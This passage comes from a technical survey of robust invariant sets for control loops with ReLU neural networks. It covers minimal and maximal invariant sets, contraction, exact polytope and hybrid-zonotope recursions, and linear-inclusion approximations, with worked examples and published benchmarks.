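In the two-attractor loop with |w| ≤ 0.1, a trajectory may never approach either minimal set. For any x between −0.2 and 0.2, the disturbance w = −0.5x is within its limits and gives x+ = 1.5x − 0.5x = x, so the state can stay at x forever. Once the state is above 0.2, it moves right, towards [1.8, 2.2], even if w = −0.1.

Three descriptions that pick out the same set in a stable linear loop with 0 in W now have different answers:

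| Description | Two-attractor loop | Saturating example, without X |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal by inclusion | [1.8, 2.2] and [−2.2, −1.8] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| Reachable from the origin, with limit points | [−2.2, 2.2] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| Smallest closed RPI set that every trajectory approaches | [−2.2, 2.2] | no bounded set |

The last entry is empty because states above 2.2 in the saturating example keep moving away forever. A designer needs the attracting set to know where the loop's state will end up, but one minimal set is enough to show that some safe operating region exists.

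Ghaemi, Kolmanovsky and Sun (2011), in *Robust Control of Linear Systems With Disturbances Bounded in a State Dependent Set*, also found that a minimal invariant set may fail to attract trajectories. They studied loops x+ = Ax + w in which A is stable but the set of possible disturbances depends on the state. One motivating case is a disturbance that can change only a little at each step, so that its last value limits its next one. They therefore define a minimal robust invariant attractor and prove that it exists when all the disturbances lie in one bounded set and the disturbance set does not suddenly grow as the state changes.

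Many neural loops fit this form, because if the plant is stable and linear and the network's command is bounded, the whole term Bu + w can be treated as a disturbance whose range depends on x. Ghaemi and colleagues first ignore this dependence and compute the infinite sum for the overall bound, which gives a set that attracts every trajectory. They then apply the forward recursion to this set repeatedly and take the intersection of the shrinking results. In the two-attractor loop, clip(x, −1, 1) + w has magnitude at most 1.1, so the first set has half-width 1.1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.2. The forward recursion maps [−2.2, 2.2] exactly onto itself, so the construction ends at once.

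Their proof follows the images of whole sets of states rather than single trajectories, which matters in this loop. Every trajectory approaches the union of [−2.2, −1.8], [−0.2, 0.2] and [1.8, 2.2], because a state in either gap moves outwards and never comes back. This union is smaller than [−2.2, 2.2], but it is not RPI. At any time, however late, some trajectories that started near the origin are only then crossing the gaps, so the set of all possible states at that time still covers the gaps.

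### How contraction restores a single set

Contraction rules out all of these complications. Suppose W is closed and the closed-loop map is a contraction with factor ρ < 1 on the whole state space. Treat one step of the forward recursion as a map that takes a set K to

Φ(K) = f(K) + W.

*Feedback and invariance under uncertainty via set-iterates* (Artstein and Raković, 2008) uses this shift from states to sets to derive minimal invariant sets, attractors and error estimates.

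Let K and L be nonempty, closed and bounded sets at Hausdorff distance d. Any point of Φ(K) has the form f(x) + w with x in K. Some y in L lies within d of x, so f(y) + w belongs to Φ(L) and lies within ρd of f(x) + w. The same argument holds with K and L swapped. The Hausdorff distance between Φ(K) and Φ(L) is therefore at most ρd, so Φ is a contraction.

The nonempty, closed and bounded sets form a complete space under the Hausdorff distance, which means that a sequence of sets that get ever closer to one another has a limit in the space. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives exactly one set F with Φ(F) = F, and the recursion converges to it from any starting set. If η₀ is the Hausdorff distance between R_0 and R_1, then

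distance from R_k to F ≤ ρᵏη₀/(1 − ρ).

F is the only minimal RPI set. Let S be any nonempty closed RPI set. If the recursion starts from a single state in S, all the resulting sets stay in S and converge to F, so F ⊆ S. Every trajectory also approaches F, at a rate of at least ρ per step. The minimal set, the late-time reachable set and the attracting set are therefore the same again.

For the earlier loop x+ = 0.25 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, ρ is 0.5. If F = [−a, b], its ends must satisfy

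a = 0.5b + 0.1 and b = 0.25a + 0.1,

so F = [−6/35, 1/7], or about [−0.171, 0.143]. The disturbances are symmetric about zero but F is not, which cannot happen in a linear loop. After four steps, the recursion gives R_4 ≈ [−0.1688, 0.1406]. The bound guarantees an error of at most 0.0125, and the actual error is about 0.0027.

R_4 lies inside F and is not RPI. Contraction also provides a safe way to enlarge it, which replaces the scaling by 1/(1 − α) in linear loops. Let η be the distance between R_k and R_{k+1}, and add a ball of radius r to R_k. One step shrinks the added layer to thickness ρr, while the recursion itself moves the set by at most η. The enlarged set is therefore RPI if η + ρr ≤ r, that is, if

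r ≥ η/(1 − ρ).

In the example, η is about 0.0016 and r is about 0.0031, which gives the RPI interval [−0.1719, 0.1438]. Since η is at most ρᵏη₀, the extra layer also shrinks geometrically with k. The argument does not require W to be convex or the disturbances to add up.

If f is a contraction on a closed and bounded RPI set D, but not necessarily on the whole state space, the same proof gives exactly one minimal RPI set inside D. For example, the two-attractor loop has slope 0.5 on [1, 3], and every state in that interval moves to a state between 1.4 and 2.6, so [1.8, 2.2] is the only minimal RPI set there. Contraction on D does not determine which minimal RPI sets exist outside D.

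### When a safe invariant set exists

For a stable linear loop and a closed X, Wang and Axehill prove that the maximal RPI set M is nonempty, meaning that some state is safe for ever, exactly when X contains the smallest RPI set F. If F ⊆ X, then F is a nonempty RPI subset of X, so M is nonempty. Conversely, if M is nonempty, it is a closed RPI set and must contain F, so F ⊆ M ⊆ X. Nguyen and colleagues report that Kolmanovsky and Gilbert had proved this equivalence in 1998 for a single matrix, together with a third equivalent condition, that X ⊖ F contains the origin.

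For a linear system, a finite computation can usually determine whether M is empty. If an outer approximation of F fits inside X, then M is nonempty. If W contains zero and some R_k extends outside X, then F does too, and M is empty. For example, if x+ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and X = [−0.19, 0.19], then R_5 has a half-width of about 0.194, so no state is guaranteed to stay in X forever. Both tests may be inconclusive only when F touches the boundary of X.

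The origin can be unsafe even when F lies in X. Wang and Axehill show that the origin belongs to M exactly when the origin and every R_k lie in X. Let W contain only the number 1, so that x+ = −0.5x + 1, and let X = [0, 0.9]. The origin moves to 1, which is outside X, so it is unsafe. But F consists of the single point 2/3, which lies in X, and M = [0.2, 0.9].

For a continuous neural loop with a closed and bounded X, a weaker form of the theorem holds. M is nonempty if and only if X contains at least one minimal RPI set. The "if" direction is immediate. For the converse, a nonempty M is closed and bounded, so any nested family of nonempty closed RPI sets inside it has a nonempty intersection, which is again RPI. By Zorn's lemma, M then contains a minimal RPI set. X must be bounded for this result, since the saturating example with X = [2.2, ∞) has M = X but no minimal RPI set.

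The number and locations of the minimal sets are not known in advance. In the two-attractor loop with X = [−1, 3], accumulation from the origin leaves X. This proves only that the origin is unsafe, but applying the test from the linear theorem would lead to the wrong conclusion that no state is safe. X contains the minimal set [1.8, 2.2], and M = [0.2, 3].

Any nonempty RPI set inside X proves that M is nonempty, and one way to find such a set is to run the forward recursion from several starting points. Proving that M is empty requires ruling out every minimal set, including any that the search missed. The backward recursion does this without finding the minimal sets. For example, X = [−1.7, 1.7] contains neither minimal set of the two-attractor loop, and the sixth iterate of the backward recursion is empty. If the loop is a contraction, F lies inside every nonempty closed RPI set, as in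 the linear case, so the test F ⊆ X is exact.

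## Exact computation with the pieces of a ReLU loop

The ReLU examples so far had one state, so each step of a recursion only moved the ends of a few intervals. With more states, a program has to handle polytopes. If X and W are polytopes and f is a continuous ReLU loop, then every iterate of the backward recursion, and of the forward recursion from the origin, is a finite union of polytopes. The limit may not be, as the Cantor set showed. A program can therefore store each iterate exactly, and the main constraint is the number of polytopes.

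### One step forward

To compute f(R_k) + W, a program cuts each polytope of R_k along the borders of the affine regions, applies each region's map to the part inside it, and adds W. It can add W to each piece separately, because (S ∪ T) + W = (S + W) ∪ (T + W). CGAL's *2D Minkowski Sums*, a manual page of a geometry software library, describes the same approach for non-convex polygons, where both polygons are split into convex parts, every pair of parts is added, and the results are united.

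One example loop doubles the state, clips the result to [−1, 1] and adds a disturbance from W = [−0.1, 0.1]. Its third forward iterate is [−0.7, 0.7]. The borders at ±0.5 cut this interval into three parts, whose images before the disturbance are {−1}, [−1, 1] and {1}. Adding W gives [−1.1, −0.9], [−1.1, 1.1] and [0.9, 1.1]. The middle interval contains the other two, so the program can delete them.

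The flat parts of this map also make forward steps much harder to compute. If the matrix C of a region is invertible, substituting x = C⁻¹(y − d) into the inequalities of a polytope gives the inequalities of its image. If C is not invertible, as on the flat parts, the program has to eliminate variables. Vincent and Schwager switch to this method for such regions.

### One step backward

A backward step never needs an inverse. To compute Pre(X_k), a program

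1. shrinks the target by W, which gives T = X_k ⊖ W;
2. pulls T back through each affine piece by substituting C_i x + d_i into the inequalities of T;
3. intersects the result with region i, where this affine map is valid, and with X;
4. collects the nonempty polytopes and removes whatever is redundant.

In the saturating example, the first step shrinks [−3, 3] to [−2.9, 2.9]. The preimage of this interval under the right-hand piece, 1.5x − 1, is [−1.267, 2.6]. That piece applies only where x ≥ 1, which leaves [1, 2.6]. The middle piece gives [−1, 1] and the left-hand piece gives [−2.6, −1]. Their union is X_1 = [−2.6, 2.6], stored as three intervals.

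If the loop has N regions and T has K polytopes, a step can produce up to N·K polytopes, so removing redundant ones is essential. Grieder and colleagues delete every polytope that the others jointly cover. They apply this to a system with two states and two linear modes, where the controller chooses the mode at each step. Without disturbances, each polytope has one preimage per mode, so 23 steps could in principle produce more than eight million polytopes. Their final controller used 346 polytopes and took 34 seconds to compute on a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV. They warn that the number can grow quickly even with this pruning.

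The stopping test X_k ⊆ X_{k+1} must also work on unions of polytopes. Several polytopes of X_{k+1} may together cover a polytope of X_k that none of them contains alone, so a program can subtract all polytopes of X_{k+1} from each polytope of X_k and check that nothing remains.

### Why a union is hard to shrink

Shrinking a single polytope by W only moves each face inwards, but shrinking the parts of a union one by one gives the wrong answer. In the saturating example, X_1 consists of [−2.6, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 2.6]. Shrinking each interval by 0.1 gives [−2.5, −1.1], [−0.9, 0.9] and [1.1, 2.5], with gaps around −1 and 1. The correct result is [−2.5, 2.5].

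The gaps make the faulty program discard safe states. From x = 4/3, the possible next states fill [0.9, 1.1]. X_1 contains this interval, but no single one of its three parts does, so the program discards 4/3, which belongs to the maximal RPI set M = [−1.8, 1.8]. By the third iterate, the program has discarded all states between 1.267 and 1.4 and between 1.444 and 1.667, although all of them are safe forever.

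Part-by-part shrinking never adds a state, so a run that grows from an RPI seed remains valid, though its sets may be smaller. The effect is worse for a run that starts from X, because its sets may no longer contain M and the removed states may be safe.

On the line, a program can avoid the problem by merging touching intervals first, but in the plane the union of touching pieces may not be convex. Let S be the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] without the corner where both coordinates exceed 1. This L-shape is the union of two overlapping rectangles, [0, 2] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 2]. Let W be the diamond |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 0.1. Centered at the state (0.94, 0.94), the diamond extends past an edge of each rectangle, so neither contains it. The diamond still lies in S, because a point in the missing corner would need both w₁ and w₂ to exceed 0.06, and their sum would then exceed 0.12. The state therefore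 belongs to S ⊖ W but to neither of the shrunk rectangles.

Rakovic, Grieder and colleagues (2004), in *Computation of invariant sets for piecewise affine discrete time systems*, show how to compute the maximal robust invariant set for piecewise affine systems and derive conditions under which a finite computation is enough. Grieder and colleagues refer to that paper for the details of shrinking a union. The difficulty disappears if the program works with the complement, that is, with what is missing from S:

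- Choose a convex polytope H that contains S, and compute D = H ⊖ W by moving its faces inwards.
- Compute the missing part E = H \ S.
- Compute F = E + (−W), the states from which some disturbance leads into E.
- Then S ⊖ W = D \ F.

To prove this, suppose z is in D but not in F. Since z is in D, z + w lies in H for every w in W. Since z is not in F, no z + w lies in E, because z + w = e with e in E would put z = e − w in F. Every z + w therefore lies in H but not in E, and so in S. Conversely, if z + W lies in S, it lies in H and avoids E, so z is in D and not in F. The encyclopedia article *Minkowski sum* defines the difference by the same identity, with the whole space in place of H.

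For the L-shape, H is the full square, D is [0.1, 1.9] × [0.1, 1.9] and E is the missing corner. The result contains the states of D with x₁ ≤ 0.9, x₂ ≤ 0.9 or x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.9. The state (0.94, 0.94) is in the result because it satisfies the third condition.

This method needs only convex shrinking, sums and set differences, but the differences take a lot of computation. Removing a polytope with m faces from a larger one can leave m convex pieces. The first contains the points that violate the first inequality, the second contains those that satisfy the first but violate the second, and so on. If the removed polytopes have 1,000 different faces in total, these cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions. In four dimensions, the limit is about 42 billion.

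Vincent and Schwager present a more general formula from earlier work that also covers non-additive disturbances. For a fixed controller, the program takes all pairs (x, w) with x in X and w in W and deletes those whose next state lies in the target. The states that appear in the remaining pairs are unsafe, and the rest of X is the predecessor. Finding these unsafe states requires projecting the remaining pairs onto the state space. For additive disturbances, shrinking the target first avoids the projection.

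### Marching from region to region

All of this requires a list of the affine regions. Testing all 2^N activation patterns of N neurons is infeasible for networks of ordinary size. Vincent and Schwager's reachable polyhedral marching method visits only the patterns that occur.

Evaluating the network at any point inside a region gives the region's activation pattern, which gives one linear inequality per neuron. Many of these are redundant. A linear program can test each one by maximising its left side subject to the others. If the maximum does not exceed the inequality's right side, the inequality is redundant. A quick check against a bounding box found up to 90% of the redundant inequalities before any linear programs had to run.

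Each remaining inequality describes a face shared with a neighbouring region. To cross that face, the program must find which neurons switch there. Neurons in later layers can switch at the same face as the neuron that produced the inequality. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes ReLU(x) and a second-layer neuron applies ReLU to that output. For x > 0 both neurons are on, and both give the inequality x ≥ 0. Crossing to x < 0 turns the first neuron off, which makes the second neuron's weighted sum zero everywhere on that side.

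Vincent and Schwager prove a rule that covers such cases. A neuron can switch only if its inequality describes the face being crossed or has become trivial, with all coefficients zero. The program works through the layers in order and sets each neuron that may switch so that its inequality is reversed or trivial on the new side.

In the saturating example, the march starts at x = 0 with ReLU(x + 1) on and ReLU(x − 1) off. Crossing x = 1 turns the second neuron on, and crossing x = −1 turns the first one off. Each new region borders only the middle one, so the march ends after three regions. It never reaches the fourth pattern, with the first neuron off and the second on, because no x produces it.

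The same procedure works with more states. The program keeps a list of patterns still to visit and adds every new neighbour to it. It can reach any region from any other by crossing faces, so it finds them all. Only the patterns have to stay in memory, since the program can move the finished polytopes and affine maps to disk.

Computing preimages takes little extra work. Whenever the march reaches a region, the program pulls the target back through that region's affine map and keeps the part inside the region. This produces the preimage one polytope at a time, which helps when a single bad state is enough to disprove safety. Vincent and Schwager tested this on aircraft collision avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. When a safety property failed, marching found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest competing exact reachability method took more than five seconds. When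 the property held, marching had to visit every relevant region and took about twice as long as that method.

### From regions to invariant sets

Once the regions are known, finding a seed takes only linear algebra. In each region, the program solves x = C_i x + d_i. A solution in the region's interior is an equilibrium, and it is stable if all eigenvalues of C_i have magnitude below 1. The program then computes an invariant polytope for that region's affine map and scales it until it fits inside the region. Taking preimages repeatedly enlarges this seed into a region of attraction, a set of states that converge to the equilibrium. Each enlarged set is also invariant because the seed is invariant.

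To compute several steps, the program can apply the one-step preimage repeatedly or join T copies of the network into one large network that computes T steps at once. Joining copies is simple, but the large network has many more regions. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to imitate a van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-state nonlinear system, running backwards in time. The network had 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten.

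The program did not need to visit all of these regions, because the learned map turned out to be a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and has a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set under such a map is also connected, so it has no separate parts. A march that starts inside the preimage can therefore stop wherever a region no longer intersects it. For the ten-step oscillator, the program visited 2,735 regions instead of 33,946 and finished in one minute instead of 16.

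A program can test for this property once it has the matrices C_i. For each r from 1 to n, it computes the determinant of the first r rows and columns of every C_i. If, for each r, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions, the map is a homeomorphism. With one state, the condition is that all slopes are nonzero and have the same sign. The saturating example passes with slopes of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and each of its backward iterates is a single interval. The loop that produced the Cantor set fails because its slopes are 3 and −3, and its preimages split.

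Disturbances can undo this advantage. Shrinking a connected target by W may break it in two, for example if the target is two large squares joined by a corridor narrower than W. The preimage then also has two parts, and a march that starts in one misses the other. With disturbances, the program therefore needs a starting point in every connected part of the shrunk target.

### An aircraft and a pendulum

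The largest loop that Vincent and Schwager analysed steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway from camera images. The two states are the distance from the centre line, up to 5 metres on either side, and the heading error, up to 15 degrees. One network approximates the camera image for a given state, a second computes the rudder command from the image, and a third predicts the next state. Together they form a single ReLU network that maps the current state to the next.

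This network had 93,298 regions, and the march took 44 hours on a desktop computer. The loop was again a homeomorphism, with three equilibria, two of them stable. After 51 backward steps, the two regions of attraction consisted of 13,805 polytopes, even though the program merged polytopes at every step. Both regions are invariant sets for the composed network. They apply to a real aircraft only to the extent that the image network and the motion network are accurate, and W would have to include any error in either network.

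If W is small enough, each of the two stable equilibria has a neighbourhood that the state cannot leave, so the loop has at least two minimal RPI sets, like the two-attractor loop of the previous section.

In the pendulum example, the network models the plant and the torque is a free input, so the result is a controlled invariant set. The network has 217 regions over angle, speed and torque. A separate toolbox ran the backward recursion from the whole domain and reached a fixed point after 61 steps and ten hours. The resulting set consists of 958 polytopes in three disconnected parts, so a single ellipsoid or convex polytope could not describe it. In the middle part, the motor can keep the pendulum from falling all the way down. In the outer two, the motor cannot bring the pendulum upright, but it can hold the pendulum on one side of the lowest position, which the pendulum was not allowed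 to cross.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope can store a union of polytopes exactly without listing each one. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gξ, where each entry of ξ ranges over [−1, 1]. Adding linear equations between the entries lets this form describe any polytope. A hybrid zonotope also restricts some entries to the values −1 and 1. Each choice of these binary entries gives one polytope, which may be empty, so n binary entries can describe up to 2ⁿ polytopes. For example, the union [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2] is the set of all 1.5b + 0.5ξ with b = ±1 and ξ in [−1, 1].

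The saving can be enormous. For the loop that produced the Cantor set, the k-th backward iterate consists of all points

x = 1/2 + b₁/3 + b₂/9 + … + b_k/3ᵏ + ξ/(2·3ᵏ).

After 20 steps, this formula has 20 binary variables and one continuous variable, while a list would need 1,048,576 intervals.

A ReLU neuron fits this form because its graph consists of two line segments, "off" and "on", and a binary variable selects between them. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) joins these graphs layer by layer into an exact description of all pairs (x, u) that satisfy u = N(x). For a linear plant, the states that move into a target are those for which Ax + Bu equals a point in the target, and this condition adds only a few linear equations.

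Each neuron adds one binary variable, six continuous variables and five equations. If X is a plain polytope, T backward steps with N neurons require T·N binary variables plus those already in the target's description. The description therefore grows linearly with the number of steps, while the number of polytopes it represents may grow exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a pendulum model with 12 neurons. The fifth backward set had 60 binary variables, which allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations, but only 31 satisfied the equations, so the set was a union of 31 polytopes. Computing 50 backward sets took 0.891 seconds, compared with 69.844 seconds for marching, and both methods gave the same sets.

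This comparison makes hybrid zonotopes look better than they are, because marching produces a list of polytopes that software can inspect directly, while a hybrid zonotope needs further computation. Even deciding whether it is empty requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation over continuous and binary variables whose worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables. The program finds the smallest bound on the continuous variables for which the equations have a solution, and the set is nonempty exactly when this bound is at most 1.

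A second experiment timed the computation for a two-state plant controlled by a network with 15 hidden neurons. The task was to prove that trajectories from a given box avoid an unsafe box for five steps. Building the backward sets took 0.007 seconds, and solving the mixed-integer programs took 0.560 seconds. The programs proved safety, whereas two methods that enclosed the backward sets in boxes raised a false alarm.

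### Disturbances, nonlinear plants and recurrent networks

The experiments with hybrid zonotopes had no disturbances, but there is a simple way to include them. Shrinking a union is hard, while adding W is easy, so the program can track the unsafe states instead of the safe ones. Let U_0 be the states outside X, within a box large enough to contain every next state from X, and let

U_{k+1} = U_0 ∪ (X ∩ f⁻¹(U_k + (−W))).

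The set U_k contains the states outside X and those from which some disturbance sequence leads out of X within k steps. The set X_k is the complement of U_k within the box. Hybrid zonotopes include their boundary, so the computation also treats the boundary of X as unsafe, which can only make the safe set smaller.

To prove invariance, the program must also check that U_{k+1} ⊆ U_k. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope lies in a polytope takes one mixed-integer program per face. But here the larger set is also a hybrid zonotope, so the program first needs a description of its complement, which is much harder to obtain. Zhang and colleagues do not attempt this test. Their sets describe behavior over a fixed number of steps and are not invariant sets.

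For a nonlinear plant, even one step is inexact, because a hybrid zonotope has only flat faces. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) enclose the plant's curved graph in a chain of polytopes and do the same for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The resulting backward sets are too large, but the size of their descriptions still grows linearly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu reduce the error by repeating the computation with enclosures that cover only the part of the state space the first run showed to be relevant. For a two-state nonlinear oscillator, one repetition gave nearly all the possible improvement.

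Overestimating the unsafe sets U_k can still yield an RPI set. Suppose a program encloses each U_k in a larger set V_k, and at some step V_{k+1} ⊆ V_k. From any state outside V_{k+1}, every next state lies outside V_k and therefore outside V_{k+1}, so the states outside V_{k+1} form an RPI subset of X. Enlarging the safe sets X_k instead would not guarantee an RPI set.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the method to recurrent networks, which carry memory values from one step to the next. It stores the initial state and the state at step t together as one hybrid zonotope, so that intersecting it with a set of initial or final states gives the exact forward or backward set, respectively. Neurons that stay on or stay off over the whole domain need no binary variable.

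Users can also cap the number of binary variables. For a neuron whose weighted sum ranges from α < 0 to β > 0, the smallest triangle containing both line segments of the ReLU graph has area −αβ/2. The program keeps the neurons with the largest triangles exact and replaces the others by their triangles. Raising the cap never enlarges the result, and a high enough cap makes it exact. In an example with two connected carts and four states, the exact sets needed three binary variables at step 2 and nine at step 5.

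These sets also cover a fixed number of steps. An invariant set for a recurrent loop would have to include the memory values, because two trajectories at the same position and speed can continue differently. The networks in the cart example have 12 memory units, so the recursion would run in far more than four dimensions.

### Where exact recursion ends in practice

The published computations differ in what they guarantee:

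| Example | States | Steps | Kind of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grieder and colleagues, two switched modes | 2 | 23 | Invariant, with a free choice of mode |
| Vincent and Schwager, oscillator | 2 | 30 | Invariant region of attraction |
| Vincent and Schwager, aircraft | 2 | 51 | Invariant regions of attraction |
| Vincent and Schwager, pendulum | 2 | 61 | Controlled invariant |
| Zhang and colleagues, linear plant or learned model | 2 | 5 to 50 | Finite horizon only |
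| Zhang and colleagues, nonlinear plant | 2 | up to 8 | Finite horizon only, approximate |
| Zhang and Xu, two carts | 4 | 5 | Finite horizon only |

None of the neural examples in the table includes a disturbance. Grieder and colleagues compute a robust invariant set for |w₁|, |w₂| ≤ 0.1, but their system has no neural network. Every step of the robust recursion is exact in principle for a ReLU loop, but these experiments do not show how large a loop the recursion is practical for.

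The number of state variables is the tightest limit. Vincent and Schwager report that the number of activation patterns that occur is closer to Nⁿ than to 2^N, where N is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. Nⁿ is only a rough guide. It gives 400 for a random network with 20 hidden neurons and two inputs, where the march found 166 regions, and 1,600 for the oscillator network, where the march found 248. Nⁿ still grows steeply with n. With 40 neurons, it gives about 2.6 million patterns for four inputs and about four billion for six.

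The aircraft march took about 1.7 seconds per region. At that rate, a million regions would take about 20 days before the first backward step could begin. With more states, each polytope also has more faces, and the set differences needed to handle disturbances produce more pieces.

The number of steps matters less if the program can merge polytopes. With 217 regions, 61 steps could in theory produce 217⁶¹ polytopes, but the pendulum's final set had only 958. Hybrid zonotopes don't need merging, but their binary variables accumulate, reaching 600 after 50 steps with 12 neurons. Exact invariant sets are realistic today for loops with two states and up to about 100,000 regions, if the user can wait for hours or days. With four states, the exact results above cover at most five steps.

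## Replacing the network by linear maps with bounded uncertainty

For loops with more state variables, one can give up exactness and return to linear theory, where each iterate of the backward recursion is a single convex polytope. One can either replace the network with a family of matrices or treat it as a well-understood controller with bounded error. Both replacements allow every next state of the true loop and usually some others.

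### Enclosing the loop in a family of matrices

A linear difference inclusion is a loop

x+ = Cx + w, with C in a fixed family of matrices and w in W.

At each step, C can be any member of the family, regardless of the state and the previous matrix. The inclusion encloses the neural loop on a set D if, for every x in D, the family contains a matrix C with f(x) = Cx.

Let S be a subset of D that is RPI for the inclusion. For any x in S and w in W, the true next state f(x) + w equals Cx + w for some C in the family, so it lies in S. Therefore S is also RPI for the neural loop. The enclosure has to hold only on S, because trajectories from S never leave it.

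A set that is RPI for the true loop need not be RPI for the inclusion, because the inclusion also allows next states that the true loop never produces. The inclusion's maximal RPI set can therefore be smaller than M, the maximal RPI set of the true loop, and may even be empty when M is large.

Every linear map sends zero to zero, so the enclosure requires f(0) = 0. If the loop's equilibrium is elsewhere, we can measure the state from that equilibrium. For a continuous ReLU loop with f(0) = 0, the set of all averages of the region matrices always encloses the loop. This is because, as in the contraction argument, f(x) = C̄x, where C̄ is an average of the region matrices along the segment from the origin to x.

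### The recursion for s matrices

If the family consists of all averages of s matrices C_1, …, C_s, then the recursion needs only these s matrices, as Wang and Axehill prove. The shrunk target X_k ⊖ W is convex, so if it contains C_1x and C_2x, it also contains every point between them. Let the inequalities p_i·x ≤ q_i describe X_k. The next iterate then consists of all x in X with

p_i·C_jx ≤ q_i − h(W, p_i) for every i and every j.

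Each old inequality produces s new ones, and the stopping test takes one linear program for each new inequality.

The lists grow quickly when the program keeps redundant inequalities. Suppose X has m faces and s is at least 2:

| Form | Inequalities after k steps | With m = 4, s = 4, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | m(sᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(s − 1) | 5,460 |
| Self-restricted | m(s + 1)ᵏ | 12,500 |
| Incremental | m(sᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(s − 1) | 5,460 |

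The numbers in the last column are for Wang and Axehill's four-matrix example, where 24 inequalities are enough to describe the result. The standard and incremental forms end with equally long lists of inequalities, but the incremental form needs more computation because it goes through every order in which the matrices can occur. To build the fifth iterate, it evaluates the support function of W 20,480 times, compared with 1,364 times for the standard form.

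Even so, the incremental form was the fastest in all of Wang and Axehill's scaling tests without removal of redundant inequalities. W was a box in these tests, so its support function was a simple sum, and the incremental form needs fewer linear programs for the stopping test. Increasing s from 1 to 6 multiplied the running time by about 59 for the standard form, 55 for the self-restricted form and 92 for the incremental form. Increasing the number of steps from 1 to 6 multiplied it by about 78, 662 and 54, respectively.

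The number of states mattered much less. Going from two to ten states added only 22 to 30%. But the tests kept X at 20 inequalities and ran for three steps, so they don't measure the effect of the extra faces that sets usually have in higher dimensions.

For a neural loop, the number of matrices is the main obstacle. With one matrix for each of the 93,298 regions of the taxiing aircraft, and four faces for X, the second iterate would already have about 35 billion inequalities. A coarser family needs far fewer matrices. If the plant is linear and has a single command, the matrix on region i is A + BK_i, where K_i is a row of n numbers. Bounding each entry of K_i by an interval that holds for all regions gives a box with 2ⁿ corners, so 16 matrices are enough for four states. But the box can also contain matrices that belong to no region. These allow more next states, so the maximal RPI set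 can only be smaller or the same.

### Region slopes and secant slopes

The choice of family can decide whether the method finds anything at all. In the saturating example, the regions have slopes 0.5 and 1.5. If the inclusion may use slope 1.5 at every state, then a state x belongs to the next iterate only if 1.5|x| + 0.1 ≤ r_k. Starting from X = [−3, 3], the half-widths are

r_k = 3.2(2/3)ᵏ − 0.2,

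which gives 1.933, 1.222, 0.748 and so on. The seventh iterate is empty, although M is [−1.8, 1.8]. The inclusion applies slope 1.5 even near zero, where the true slope is 0.5.

The secant slope f(x)/x, which is the slope of the line from the origin to (x, f(x)), describes the loop better. It is 0.5 for |x| ≤ 1 and 1.5 − 1/|x| for |x| > 1. On [−1.8, 1.8], the secant slopes run from 0.5 to 1.5 − 1/1.8 ≈ 0.944. The largest possible next state is (1.5 − 1/1.8) · 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.8, so [−1.8, 1.8] is RPI for the inclusion, and this family of linear maps recovers M exactly.

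The secant slopes depend on the interval. On [−3, 3] they reach 1.167, and the recursion again ends with the empty set, at step 12. A program can avoid this by recomputing the slopes on each new iterate. The half-widths are then 3, 2.486, 2.173, 1.994 and so on, approaching 1.8. Alternatively, the program can try an interval and check it. Every interval [−r, r] with r between 0.2 and 1.8 passes.

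A family of linear maps that gives the maximal set exactly can greatly overestimate the minimal one. With slopes up to 0.944, disturbances can accumulate to 0.1/(1 − 0.944) = 1.8, so the minimal RPI set of the inclusion is also [−1.8, 1.8], nine times as wide as the true minimal set, [−0.2, 0.2]. If the inclusion is built on [−1, 1] instead, the only secant slope is 0.5 and the inclusion gives the true minimal set exactly.

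### Why exactness is unlikely with more states

In one dimension, f(x)/x is the only slope that fits at a given state. With n states, f(x) = Cx gives n equations for the n² entries of C, so many matrices fit. Consider the undisturbed loop

x₁+ = 2 ReLU(min(x₂, x₁ − x₂)), x₂+ = 2 ReLU(min(x₁, x₂ − x₁)).

At most one of the two outputs is positive, so the state is on an axis after one step and at zero after two. The region matrix sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) where x₂ is between 0 and x₁/2, and to (0, 2x₁) where x₁ is between 0 and x₂/2. These are the two matrices from the earlier example of unstable switching, so an inclusion that contains both is unstable.

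A different family of matrices works for the same loop. Each matrix multiplies one coordinate by a number between 0 and 1 and sets the other to zero. These matrices reproduce f because 2 min(x₂, x₁ − x₂) never exceeds x₁, and they keep every square centred at the origin invariant. Finding this family required knowing how this particular loop behaves, and with a trained network one would have to search for such a family.

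Even a well-chosen family may not recover M exactly. As with a single matrix, the maximal RPI set of an inclusion is convex if X is. Wang and Axehill also prove that it is symmetric about the origin if X and W are. In a neural loop, M can lack both properties.

Free switching is another source of error. In the saturating example, the secant slope on [−1.8, 1.8] is largest at the two endpoints, which are also the states closest to leaving the interval. In the plane, however, the boundary of a set is a curve, and the loop may push the state outwards strongly at one boundary point and weakly at another. The inclusion can apply the strongest push at every point, including points where that push would take the state out of the set but the true loop would not.

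### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

Many networks learn to imitate an existing controller that is too slow to run on the machine itself. Let κ(x) be the command of this baseline controller, and let e(x) = N(x) − κ(x) be the network's error. For a linear plant, the neural loop is then

x+ = Ax + Bκ(x) + Be(x) + w.

Suppose S is RPI for the baseline loop x+ = Ax + Bκ(x) + v, where v ranges over a set V. If Be(x) + w lies in V for every x in S and w in W, then every possible next state of the neural loop from x in S is also a possible next state of the baseline loop from x, so S is RPI for the neural loop too.

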